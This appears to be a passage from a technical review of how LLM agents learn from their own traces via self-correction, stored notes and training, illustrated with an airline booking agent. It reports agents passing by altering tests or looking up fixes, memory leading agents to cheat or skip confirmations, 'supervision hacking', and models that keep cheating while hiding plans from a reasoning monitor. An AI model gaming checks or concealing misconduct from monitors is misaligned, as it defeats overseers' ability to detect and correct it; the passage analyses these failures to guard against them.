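Reflexion reported a gain of 20% on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. Huang and colleagues point out that the benchmark's correct answers guided the loop there too. When they repeated the test on 100 questions, GPT-4's score rose from 49% to 59% with the answers and fell to 43% without them. An agent answering a customer's question doesn't have the correct answer to guide it. Reflexion's other results are more relevant to agents that have real feedback, such as programming agents that can run tests before they submit anything. On ALFWorld,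 a set of household tasks in a text simulation, Reflexion gained 22% over strong baselines within 12 rounds. On the HumanEval programming tasks, it solved 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without reflection, according to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026).

Self-Refine had no outside signal of which answers were wrong, and its results differ by task. It raised GPT-4's share of optimised programs from 27.3% to 36.0%, but its mathematics score only from 92.9% to 93.1%. In 94% of the mathematics cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. Self-Refine reports gains of more than 5% when an outside source indicated which answers were wrong.

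Some of the gains from revision on writing tasks may come from a weak first prompt. Madaan and colleagues reported that revision raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67% on a task that required writing a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts. Huang and colleagues noticed that the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the initial prompt. When they gave the full instructions at the start, a single answer scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

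Revision also has to improve results enough to justify the extra model calls. Each round takes two more, which an evaluator could use to generate independent answers instead. In a test on school mathematics, three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated each other for two rounds reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

More recent evidence is more favorable. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that when errors were inserted into their written reasoning, a range of open-weight models often corrected them as they continued. But planted errors may be easier for a model to notice than its own, as they seem to be in failure attribution. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, repeated reflection raised the Claude model's repair rate to 60.8%. At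 that rate, an agent with 70% accuracy could spoil up to a quarter of its right answers and still become more accurate. But telling the model where it had located the error cut its repair rate from 29.1% to 12.8%, perhaps because that location was often wrong.

A cautious critic can keep *b* low. The prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) allows the critic to object only if it identifies a specific factual mistake or logical fallacy, and forbids the critic from writing a new answer. An airline could go further and let the agent revise only when a tool result contradicts the draft, as the fare class from the database does at step 5.

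### Do notes and better prompts help with later tasks?

GEPA beat MIPROv2, then the leading method for optimising prompts, by more than 10%, including a 12% gain in accuracy on the mathematics competition AIME 2025. It also scored higher than GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights, even though GRPO used 24,000 runs. When an agent fails mainly because an instruction is unclear, a few traces can be enough to find the problem.

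Stored notes have a weaker track record. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) retested Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, using WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites. They used GPT-5-mini, a stronger baseline than in the original experiments, and averaged results over three runs of the full task sequence.

| Test | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
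|---|---|---|---|
| Original result, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.7% | 36.3% | |
| Original result, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 684 tasks | 46.7% | | 53.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, usual task order | 54.8% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, one shuffled order | 54.8% | 49.1% | 49.8% |

ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points could be chance (*p* = 0.23). When the tasks were shuffled, both methods did worse than no memory. Unlike customers' requests, the benchmark's tasks usually run roughly from easy to hard, so an agent fills its memory with successes before it reaches the difficult ones.

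Memory also made results less repeatable. On tasks using the code-hosting site GitLab, the gap between the best and worst of three runs grew from 4.4 to 7.8 points, because a chance event early in a run changes the notes used in all later tasks. When Ye and colleagues read the notes, they found advice to use programming interfaces, even though the environment allowed only a browser. Giving the note-writer a description of the environment and detailed rubrics recovered 31% of the loss.

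Notes that developers prepare in advance and then freeze have produced better results. *Trace2Skill* (2026) condenses many traces into a static folder of instructions, which improved pass rates in two fair tests of transfer. On extracting data from PDF files, with traces from one dataset and test tasks from another, the pass rate rose from 76.9% to 85.3%. On editing slides, it rose from 72.5% to 88.8% on presentations that had not appeared in the traces. In *EvoClawBench* (2026), agents wrote instructions from their own runs and then repeated the same tasks, but even on those tasks the instructions did not help consistently.

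*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether notes are needed at all by comparing methods that summarise old traces with putting the traces themselves into the agent's context. The table gives success rates for GPT-5.4-mini on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, and on ALFWorld.

| What the agent reads | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
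|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 54% |
| All raw traces | 59% | 90% |
| 64 raw traces | 58% | 92% |
| ACE, written with access to correct outcomes | 57% | 85% |
| ACE | 52% | 79% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 52% | 65% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 52% | 58% |

Raw traces of past runs raised ALFWorld success from 54% to about 90%, so they clearly contain useful information. Summarising them into notes lost some of that information, although notes did better in two of the seven combinations of model and benchmark. Results from other studies also vary. *REM* (2026) cites earlier work in which abstract procedures transferred more reliably than detailed traces. In *Memory Tax* (2026), with a 4-billion-parameter model, notes could beat raw traces on web tasks, but several note-writing methods did worse on tool use, including τ²-bench. An airline should therefore try raw traces first and adopt notes only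 if they do better on separate test cases.

Raw traces cost more than notes to include in an agent's context. Including a 10,000-token trace in each of a run's 20 model calls adds 200,000 input tokens, whereas a 200-token note adds 4,000. Providers often charge less for repeated text, but the context also has a size limit, and a store of real runs will exceed it.

Developers can also use traces to repair the scaffold. *CoTrace* (2026) describes how automatic optimisation grew from prompts in 2022 to tools, middleware and whole agents. In *Self-Harness* (2026), software groups failed traces by failure pattern, and the agent's own model proposes small edits to its scaffold. The software tests each edit on the tasks that produced the traces and on held-out tasks, and adopts it only if it passes. For the airline, a useful edit would print the fare class in the confirmation message directly from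 the database. This would prevent the false statement at step 5 even if the agent didn't read or follow a note.

### Wrong verdicts stored as lessons

If a lenient judge passed the airline run, the note-writer might store the advice "once the customer confirms, cancel the booking and pay the refund". The next agent would then have a reason to repeat the mistake.

*Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that most memory methods avoid this problem in experiments by learning from true outcomes, unit tests or benchmark labels. ReasoningBank relies on an LLM judge instead. Even Ye and colleagues gave their note-writer the true outcomes, because they found a judge's verdicts too noisy. A deployed agent without them could do worse than their figures suggest.

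*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models approve their own wrong answers to factual questions before storing them. The rate was 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 41% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for GPT-5.4-mini, but these figures can't be used to rank the models because of differences in grading.

Such errors can reinforce each other. Let *e* be the share of tasks the agent gets wrong, with *s* and *f* again the shares of right and wrong answers that the critic passes. The share of stored "successes" that are wrong is then

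*q* = *ef* / (*ef* + (1 − *e*)*s*)

With *e* = 0.3, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.4, this is 16%. But wrong examples also raise the agent's error rate. Asadolahi and colleagues model this as *e* = *e*₀ + *κq*, where *e*₀ is the error rate with no wrong examples in the store, and they measured *κ* at about 0.38 for an agent that writes database queries. With *e*₀ = 0.3, the two equations settle at *q* = 21.5% and *e* = 38%. In this example, the share of wrong examples levels off, but at 21.5% rather than the 16% that the critic's leniency alone would produce.

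Having another model, GPT-5.4, regrade the stored entries raised the correlation between their scores and the truth only from 0.22 to 0.32, because that model tended to err on the same answers. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81. On BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, an agent scored 52.4% without memory and 54.0% with self-graded memory. It scored 56.9% when a check that did not use the correct answers lowered the scores of suspicious entries. Self-graded memory was therefore slightly better than none, but its errors removed more than half of the gain that the agent got from memory with the check.

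A lesson can also mislead agents if its writer has access to the correct answer. *Hippo* (2026) describes a task that asked for a user's GitLab projects with more than 100 stars, where the correct answer was "N/A". The note-writer could see this answer and wrote a lesson that advised returning "N/A" if no project qualified. Agents given the lesson on three related tasks answered "N/A" although qualifying projects existed, and they failed all eight attempts at each task. A later version hid the answer from the note-writer and left out lucky successes. Its lesson explained how to sort the projects and check their stars, and agents succeeded in all eight attempts at each task. Because both changes were introduced together, the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered.

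Deleting a wrong note may not remove its error from the agents' memory. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error that only misleads later runs from one that also enters new notes written from those runs. The second kind remains in the new notes after the original is deleted. To find those notes, the airline needs traces that record which notes each agent had read, which is another reason to store all inputs.

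### Notes that lose detail when a model rewrites them

Many systems ask a model to merge new lessons into old ones after every task. *Agentic Context Engineering* describes a case where the model had to rewrite its whole collection of lessons each time. Once the collection was large, the model compressed it into a much shorter summary, and performance dropped sharply.

Zhang and colleagues show that repeatedly rewriting notes hurts performance even when every lesson comes from a correct solution. They chose 33 ARC-AGI-type visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory at least once in ten attempts. The model then wrote and updated notes from the correct solutions to those same puzzles. Its average success rate was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles, and 38.5% after ten. The drop after one pass is small enough to be chance, but the drop after ten is not.

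To find out what did the damage, the team restricted what the model could do to the notes in a related experiment.

| How the model updates its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only adds notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes, but never rewrites | 64.0% |
| Only adds notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps raw traces, writes no notes | 76.6% |

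Rewriting notes was harmful, and so was showing the model its old notes, presumably because the model repeated the mistakes in them. Deleting notes helped. Even one bad entry can do a lot of harm. In a simulated web shop, one stored procedure led agents to keep clicking "Next" instead of buying the product, and removing it raised the pass rate.

The decline also occurred with stronger models. A coding agent with full control over its notes improved at first and then got worse with each of the four models tested. With GPT-5.5, accuracy was 78% without notes, peaked at 80% with them, and fell to 68% after 400 steps. With Claude Sonnet 5, the corresponding figures were 40%, 58% and 48%, so the agent still ended up more accurate than it was without notes. Some of each decline would have appeared even if the agent had not got worse, because the test had only 50 puzzles and the best of many measurements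 is partly luck.

Rewriting a note can keep what matters. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows a note about a desk lamp through repeated updates on ALFWorld. The updates kept the useful operation and added supporting evidence for it, while dropping the details of single tasks. But this is one run, and a note, like a ledger, can lose a decisive detail. With the original traces, the airline could restore that detail.

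### Unsafe habits kept because they succeeded

A lesson from a successful, harmless run can still cause harm in a different task. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect notes only from harmless tasks, then asked them to do harmful ones in a web browser. As a control, they replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length.

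| Harmful tasks completed | No notes | With notes | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The control rules out prompt length as the cause. Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to the content of the notes, which explain how to complete tasks but never when to stop. Showing the agent more notes at once made the effect worse. Adding notes about refused tasks reduced the harm, but agents then also refused harmless requests.

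*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found a related problem in agents that stored past runs with their success scores. The agents learned shortcuts that had been associated with high scores, and behaved unsafely in situations where the same models without memory never did. For example, if an airline scored its agent by customer satisfaction, many of the highest-rated runs would include improper refunds, because these please customers, and the agent could learn to issue them.

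Sometimes an agent learns a sound lesson but applies it too widely. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asked an agent to skip confirmations during a routine clean-up. The agent remembered this and later acted on high-stakes tasks without checking. On a test of cheating, the stronger Claude models cheated more with memory than without it. If a frequent traveller once told the airline's agent "no need to ask, just do it" about a seat change, the agent could make the same mistake and later cancel a booking without step 5.

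Lessons also go out of date. In *Experience Rot* (2026), a tool changed after agents had learned to use it. Agents then succeeded in 46% of later tasks when the conversation contained one earlier task, but in only 26% when it contained ten. When the tool had not changed, they succeeded in 97–100%. More practice made them rely more on what they remembered. The success rate fell less for agents with written notes than for agents that could see the old conversation. Those with notes also checked the documentation more often, in 24–34% of cases compared with 2%.

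One remedy is to test a lesson before storing it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tries each lesson on the original case, on similar cases where it should help, on cases that only look similar, and on tasks the agent could already do. Suppose the airline's note-writer proposes "never cancel a basic economy booking". This lesson would prevent the failure in the invented example and pass on similar bookings. But it would fail when the airline had cancelled the customer's flight, because the rules let that customer cancel the booking. The note-writer would then have to add the exception, or the airline could enforce the rule in the cancellation tool instead of storing a note.

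## Training a model on stored runs

A stored note takes up space in the agent's context, and the agent may ignore it. Training on past runs changes the model's weights instead, so the agent needs no reminder to behave differently. But nobody can read the change in the weights or delete a single lesson afterwards, so choosing runs carefully matters more than choosing notes carefully.

### From a trace to a training example

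Developers first select the runs to train on. In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept a run only if its result passed an automatic check. In their artificial environments, each task requirement has its own test, and a run has to pass all of them.

An agent can pass such tests by cheating. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the agent producing their training runs sometimes looked up a bug's fix in the project's version history, so they hid that history. They also discarded runs that had passed by altering the tests. Removing about 500 low-quality runs from 14,600 raised the trained model's success rate from 40.4% to 41.0%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Runs without cheating also need cleaning. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) reports that raw traces from strong models often contained repeated text, calls to undefined tools and arguments that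 software could not read.

The next step is to remove private data, because a model can memorise training text and repeat it to a stranger. Developers can replace each name, address and booking code with an invented one, but must use the same replacement throughout a trace. If booking B's code were replaced with one value at step 3 of the airline run and another at step 6, the model would learn to cancel bookings that no tool had returned. Developers must make these replacements before training, because deleting a trace later does not remove what the model learned from it.

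Software then converts the trace into the exact format that the model uses for messages and tool calls. It also labels each token by its origin. The model should learn to produce its own outputs, not those of the database or the customer, so the training loss includes a *mask*:

*L*(*θ*) = −Σⱼ *m*ⱼ log π_θ(*x*ⱼ | *x*₁, …, *x*ⱼ₋₁)

Here π_θ is the probability that a model with weights *θ* assigns to token *x*ⱼ given all the tokens before it. The mask *m*ⱼ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for instructions, customer messages and tool results. *POINTS-Seeker* (2026) gives the loss in this form, averaged over the training examples.

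Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.5 to the agent's next tool call and 0.01 to the database's answer. Without a mask, these would add 0.69 and 4.61 to the loss, so training would mostly teach the model to guess what the database contains. Masking the answer leaves only the 0.69. The model can still see the answer, as *TriPhysBench* (2026) stresses, so it still learns to act on it.

Tao and colleagues also mask steps that ended in a tool failure or a failed test, as *Let It Flow* (2025) does for tool errors. The model can then learn how the agent recovered without learning to make the mistake. But this masking depends on an error message, and the misreading at step 4 of the airline run didn't produce one. A developer who found the misreading could mask everything from step 4 onwards and still train on steps 2 and 3.

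### Imitating successful runs

The simplest training method applies the masked loss to successful runs. According to *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), early methods such as AgentTuning and FireAct (both 2023) collected traces from a strong model and trained smaller models to imitate them. Many developers now sample runs and train the model to imitate only those that pass a check, a procedure called *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*.

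Imitation alone can produce large gains. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on about 18,000 traces from a much larger model, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23.2% to 52.6%. The traces accounted for 25.6 points of the gain. Masking errors and ordering the tasks from easy to hard added the other 3.8.

Yuan and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,395 verified traces and tested it on two parts of τ²-bench. They then added a second training stage that used pairs of better and worse decisions.

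| Training | Retail | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 36.0% | 52.4% |
| Imitation | 73.7% | 96.5% | 85.1% |
| Imitation, then pairs | 79.8% | 96.5% | 88.2% |

The average combines very different results from the two parts. Imitation added 60.5 points in telecom but only 5.0 in retail, which is closer to the airline's work. The pairs had no effect in telecom, where little was left to gain, but added 6.1 points in retail.

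### Pairs of better and worse runs

Imitation tells the model what to do but not what to avoid. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) uses a better output *y*⁺ and a worse one *y*⁻ that follow the same history *h*. Its loss is

*L*(*θ*) = −log σ(*β*[log(π_θ(*y*⁺|*h*)/π_ref(*y*⁺|*h*)) − log(π_θ(*y*⁻|*h*)/π_ref(*y*⁻|*h*))])

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and *β* sets how strongly the difference counts. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better output and halves that of the worse one, the bracket becomes ln 4, and with *β* = 0.5 the loss falls to 0.41.

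The loss would be the same if the better output became half as likely and the worse one an eighth as likely. Training can therefore make both less likely and shift probability to outputs that nobody has evaluated.

Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization, from 2024, was an early version for agents. After a first round of imitation, the agent attempted the tasks itself, and training paired its failed runs with successful ones. But pairing whole runs also makes the good steps in a failed run less likely. *TriPhysBench* masks the part that both runs share. In the airline case, this would protect steps 2 and 3 if the successful run began the same way.

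Yuan and colleagues compare single decisions instead:

1. The model works on a task while software saves the state of the environment at several decision points.
2. At each point, software restores that state and the model writes alternative outputs.
3. The model finishes the task from each alternative, always choosing its most probable next token.
4. A program checks the results. If one branch succeeded and another failed, the two outputs at the decision point form a pair.

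Only those two outputs enter the loss. For the airline, a pair could contain the false message at step 5 and a message with the correct fare class. The method produced just 1,150 pairs, which were enough for the gains in the table. But it continues the run only once from each output, so a later mistake can make a good decision look bad. It also needs an environment that software can restore. An airline could not build these pairs from its traces alone, and would need a copy of the booking system and a simulated customer.

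### Credit for single steps

In *AgentBrew*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to learn from raw runs without checking whether they had succeeded. They collected about 8,500 runs in GitHub, the note-taking application Notion and the database PostgreSQL. In many of them, the agent had failed at its original task. For each run, a language model read the tool calls and results and wrote a new instruction *Î* describing what the agent had actually achieved.

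The method then gives each action *aₜ* credit for how much it helps a reference model predict that instruction:

*w*ₜ = log π_ref(*Î* | steps up to *t*) − log π_ref(*Î* | steps before *t*)

Software sets negative credits to zero and scales the rest so that the largest in each run is 2. The scaled credits *w̃*ₜ become weights in the imitation loss:

*L*(*θ*) = −Σₜ *w̃*ₜ log π_θ(*a*ₜ | *Î*, *h*ₜ)

The table applies this to the airline run, using invented values. The middle columns give −log π_ref(*Î*), which is high when the instruction is hard to predict.

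| Tool call | Before the call | After the call | Credit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2, look up the account | 40 | 34 | 6 | 0.92 |
| Step 3, retrieve the bookings | 34 | 25 | 9 | 1.38 |
| Step 6, cancel B | 25 | 12 | 13 | 2.00 |
| Step 7, refund $480 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 1.23 |

The credits add up to 36, the total drop from 40 to 4. But the new instruction would be something like "cancel booking B and refund $480", so the wrong cancellation gets the highest weight. The method teaches a model to use tools but not to follow rules, so an airline would have to check every rewritten instruction against its rules before training.

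Lyu and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B's average accuracy rose from 9.5% to 18.2% after training with credits. Training it to imitate all the runs gave 10.3%, and training it to imitate only those an LLM judge approved gave 12.3%. There were only 77 test tasks. The untrained model solved seven, the model trained on approved runs solved nine, and the model trained with credits solved 15. The six-task difference between the two trained models could be chance. The model trained with credits also had a higher average partial score, at 58.7 compared with 48.4 for the model trained on approved runs.

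Asking a model to grade the actions directly worked less well. On Notion, Qwen3-32B's own grades produced a partial score of 54.7, below the 61.6 from weighting every action equally.

### Offline reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores. The *offline* form uses a fixed collection of runs whose scores are already known. Let *R* be a run's score and *A*, its *advantage*, the difference between *R* and the average score of the other runs on the same task. A basic loss is

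*L*(*θ*) = −Σₜ *A* log π_θ(*y*ₜ | *h*ₜ)

Suppose the store has four runs on one task, and only the first succeeded. The successful run's advantage is 1 − 0 = 1, and each failed run's advantage is 0 − 1/3 ≈ −0.33. Training makes the outputs in the successful run more likely and the outputs in the failed runs less likely. If all four runs had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. Imitation is the special case where the advantage *A* is 1 for every successful run and 0 for every failed run.

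The negative terms make the loss fall without bound as the probability of a failed output approaches zero, so training needs some limit on how much the model may change. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) uses a related objective to train code models on existing program submissions and their test results, so developers don't have to generate and run new programs during training.

Diao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPD*, combine stored histories with new outputs. The model reads a history up to some step and writes eight possible responses. A larger teacher model scores them, and software never executes them. The score of response *i* is

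*r*ᵢ = Σₖ [log π_T(*y*ᵢₖ | ·) − log π_old(*y*ᵢₖ | ·)]

summed over the tokens of its action, where π_T is the teacher, π_old is the model before the update, and the dot stands for everything before the token. The advantage is *A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ minus the average of the eight scores. For the airline, suppose the history ends at step 3. If six responses propose to cancel A and score 1, and two propose B and score −3, the average is 0. Training then favours the six and works against the two.

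The main part of the loss, for a single token, is

*L*(*θ*) = −min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*)*A*)

where *ρ* is the token's new probability divided by its old one. With *ε* = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the model gains nothing more from raising a token's probability by over 20% in one update. Diao and colleagues add a second loss that scores individual tokens, and penalties for repeated actions and wrong formats.

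With the new method and a teacher trained by imitation, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 96.6% on ALFWorld and 59.4% on WebShop, a simulated shop, compared with 90.6% and 51.6% for plain imitation. The new method had help from a larger teacher, so the comparison somewhat favours it. With a different teacher, it scored 69.3% on ALFWorld, far below plain imitation. The advantage reflects the teacher's preference for a response, so a response can have a high advantage and still fail.

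### Why old runs mislead

A stored run contains only the situations that its agent reached. A model trained on stored runs makes different choices and reaches situations missing from the data. If it has a 2% chance of entering such a situation at each step, it completes a 50-step run without entering one only 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. For example, an airline's successful runs contain no case where the agent notices at step 7 that it has just cancelled the wrong booking, so a model trained to imitate them has no example of what to do next.

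Reinforcement learning has a standard correction for data from another agent. It weights each run by how much more likely the new model is to produce it than the old agent was:

*W* = ∏ₜ π_θ(*y*ₜ | *h*ₜ) / π_old(*y*ₜ | *h*ₜ)

The product becomes unstable over long runs. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 50 steps gives a weight of about 117, while a ratio of 0.9 gives about 0.005. If one of a hundred runs has a weight of 117 and the others have a weight of 1, that run has more influence than the other 99 together. The effective sample size, commonly measured as (Σ*W*)²/Σ*W*², is then 3.4, so the hundred runs are worth about as much as three or four equally weighted ones.

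Clipping each ratio separately, as in the loss above, avoids the huge weights but no longer corrects for how often the new model would reach each situation. *REGEN* (2026) lists two other remedies: keeping the new model close to the old agent and using deliberately low estimates for actions with little data. All three help, but none adds the experience missing from the stored runs.

The correction also requires the old agent's probabilities, which traces from closed models or people usually don't include. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls it a trap to reuse another model's traces in methods whose ratios assume that the model being trained produced the attempts. Those traces are still suitable for imitation and DPO.

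Results from Diao and colleagues suggest that a teacher model can also give poor guidance on histories unlike those it was trained on. On WebShop, a teacher trained on fresh runs succeeded 64.8% of the time, compared with 59.7% for one trained by imitation. But the imitation-trained teacher produced the better student, which succeeded 59.4% of the time, compared with 53.4% for the other teacher's student. This may be because the stored histories came from runs like those the imitation-trained teacher had learned from.

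### Stored runs compared with fresh ones

*Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), divides training methods by where the traces come from. *Off-policy* methods use traces from elsewhere, including older versions of the model, while *on-policy* methods use runs that the current model has just produced. Zhao, Wang and colleagues argue that off-policy traces can expose a model to behaviour it would rarely find by itself, and that training on its own fresh runs corrects its behaviour in the situations it actually reaches.

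Diao and colleagues tested training on stored runs and training on fresh runs, using the same tasks and two sizes of model. They used GRPO for the fresh runs, a method that compares several new attempts at each task.

| Test and model size | Imitation of stored runs | GRPO on fresh runs |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 90.6% | 72.8% |
| ALFWorld, 3 billion | 94.5% | 89.1% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 51.6% | 56.8% |
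| WebShop, 3 billion | 59.7% | 64.8% |
| Search questions, 1.5 billion | 37.0% | 37.7% |
| Search questions, 3 billion | 42.0% | 44.5% |

Stored runs worked better on ALFWorld, while fresh runs worked better on the other two benchmarks. The advantage of stored runs was clearest with the smaller model, which may have had trouble finding successful household procedures by trial. Each evaluation round on WebShop had only 128 attempts, so the five-point gap there could be due to chance, although it appears at both model sizes. The stored runs were also expert demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of using stored runs from the effect of learning from experts. An airline's own traces would contain many more mistakes.

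Diao and colleagues compared their method, which trains on stored runs, with a version that generated new runs throughout training. Each training step was 12.4 times faster with stored runs on ALFWorld and 4.7 times faster on search questions. The stored-run version scored higher on ALFWorld and WebShop and slightly lower on search. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, notes that developers can reuse one stored collection to try many training settings, but that the best examples in the collection generally limit what the model can learn.

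Imitation can erase older skills. When Diao and colleagues trained a model by imitation on WebShop, then ALFWorld, then search, its WebShop score fell from 51.6% to 22.7%, then to 2.3%. With their own method, the score rose from 52.3% to 57.0%, then fell to 50.8%. This is strong evidence against using imitation to train on one new task after another. It applies less to an airline that keeps its old traces, because the airline could mix them into each new round of training.

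The two approaches also work well together. Yuan and colleagues began with imitation, then used the trained model to generate the branches for its preference pairs. *FC-SWE* (2026) trains a coding agent on fresh runs, in which the agent makes a second attempt after reading its failed patch and the test feedback. The trained agent repaired 19.0% of its failures, compared with 12.6% for an agent trained to make second attempts without seeing the first attempt.

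### When the judge labels failures as successes

Where no program can check the outcome, developers often let an LLM judge select the runs. As with self-graded memory, some of what the judge keeps is wrong. If 300 of 1,000 runs succeed, a judge that keeps 85% of successes (*s* = 0.85) and 15% of failures (*f* = 0.15) selects 255 successes and 105 failures, so about 29% of the training examples are wrong. If only 100 runs succeed, the share rises to about 61%. Selection is therefore least reliable on hard tasks, where developers most want the agent to improve.

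Even so, a model that reproduced the kept runs exactly would succeed 71% of the time instead of 30%. Systematic errors by the judge are a greater danger than random ones, which slow progress but do not stop it.

Suppose that 100 of the 700 failures end with a report so convincing that the judge always passes them, and that it passes only five of the other 600. The judge passes 105 of the 700 failures, so *f* is still 0.15. Each round of training then reproduces the mix of runs that the judge kept in the previous round.

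| Training rounds | True successes | Convincing failures | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% | 36% |
| 1 | 71% | 28% | 88% |
| 2 | 68% | 32% | 90% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 90% |

After the first round, the agent gets worse while its measured pass rate rises slightly. Real training does not copy the mix so exactly, but it changes the agent in the same direction, because the convincing failures pass more often than real successes do. In the airline's case, training would favour confident reports like the one at step 8. People would have to compare a sample of the kept runs with the booking data to notice this.

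A judge can also be too strict. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment on Notion, the judge rejected nearly all the runs. The model trained on the few that remained solved none of the 28 test tasks, while one trained on every run solved two (7.1%).

### Whole traces, partial traces and failed runs

A complete trace is best for an audit but may not be best for training. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) trained models on written solutions with the middle cut out, usually about 20% of the text. They compared this with several other ways to shorten a solution. The scores are Qwen2.5-32B's averages on mathematics and science tests.

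| What the model trains on | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 73.5 |
| Beginning and end | 75.2 |
| Beginning only | 73.7 |
| End only | 71.8 |
| Steps chosen at random | 70.9 |
| Version shortened by Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.1 |

Most of the 1.7-point gain comes from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, so partial reasoning worked about as well as full reasoning. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 64.5 and 63.9. Weaker models gained little or nothing, perhaps because they cannot fill in the missing steps. The version rewritten by another model did much worse, even though that model was told to keep all essential steps. Developers who need shorter examples are therefore better off cutting text than having a model summarise it.

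These tests covered mathematics, science, code and general language, not agents that use tools. Written solutions often contain abandoned attempts in the middle, but the middle steps of an agent's trace may contain the fact that everything else depends on. If a developer cut steps 3 to 5 from a correct version of the airline run, the model would learn to cancel a booking without checking the fare or asking the customer.

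Two studies of agents have trimmed traces more selectively, choosing what to remove by its function rather than its position. *Let It Flow* keeps only the turns that matter for the current subtask. To train an agent that works with images, *FaithEyes* (2026) uses only the last of two tool calls, because the model could otherwise learn to make a wrong call first and then correct it.

Failed runs can be useful too. Tao and colleagues added about 4,000 runs in which the agent had found the faulty file but not repaired it, and the trained model's success rate rose by 1.2 points. Lyu and colleagues ranked their Notion runs by quality, and even the worst quarter raised the partial score from 67.1 to 70.1.

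Other methods use failures to produce better examples. In *Motif 3* (2026), a preliminary model searches failed runs for decisions that are likely to go wrong, and developers build training examples around them. *FailForge* (2026) targets tasks that ordinary selection would drop because every attempt failed. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) gave a teacher agent hints drawn from both failed runs and correct solutions. The agent's success rate rose from 23.5% to 69.3%, so it produced far more traces to imitate, though the failures alone do not account for the gain.

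### Training against an auditor's findings

An airline that finds false fare descriptions in its agent's traces will want to train the agent to stop making them. It could penalise every run that a scanner flags, but the agent can learn to avoid the signs of misconduct that the scanner detects without changing its conduct. Researchers have seen some models do this with their written reasoning. When penalised in training for reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, these models kept cheating but stopped writing down the plan.

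In the table's invented example, a run earns 1 point for passing the task's test and loses 1 point if the scanner flags it.

| Behaviour | Passes the test | Scanner flags it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 60% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Open cheating | 95% | 90% | 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 95% | 10% | 0.85 |

With the scanner, open cheating has a lower expected reward than honest work, but concealed cheating still has a higher one. To change that, the scanner would have to catch more than 35% of the concealed cases. If the model tries concealment, training will reinforce it, and the falling number of flags will look like an improvement.

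Removing flagged runs from imitation data has a milder version of this effect. Suppose a store contains 90 openly dishonest runs and 10 concealed ones. After filtering with the same scanner, nine of each remain. The model trains on far fewer bad examples, which is a benefit, but half of them are concealed, up from a tenth.

Diao and colleagues had a related problem they call "supervision hacking", in which a model could earn good scores from its teacher by repeating the same action, without making better decisions. Penalising repetition helped. Without the penalties and the format checks, success on ALFWorld fell from 69.3% to 62.0% with one teacher and from 96.6% to 95.3% with the other. But a program can't recognise a misleading message to a customer as easily as it can recognise repetition.

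In September 2026, OpenAI's practice was to hide models' reasoning from the automated graders used in training. This avoids directly rewarding a model for making its reasoning look innocent, so auditors can still learn something from that reasoning. The protection is incomplete because training on the visible answers may also change how the model reasons.

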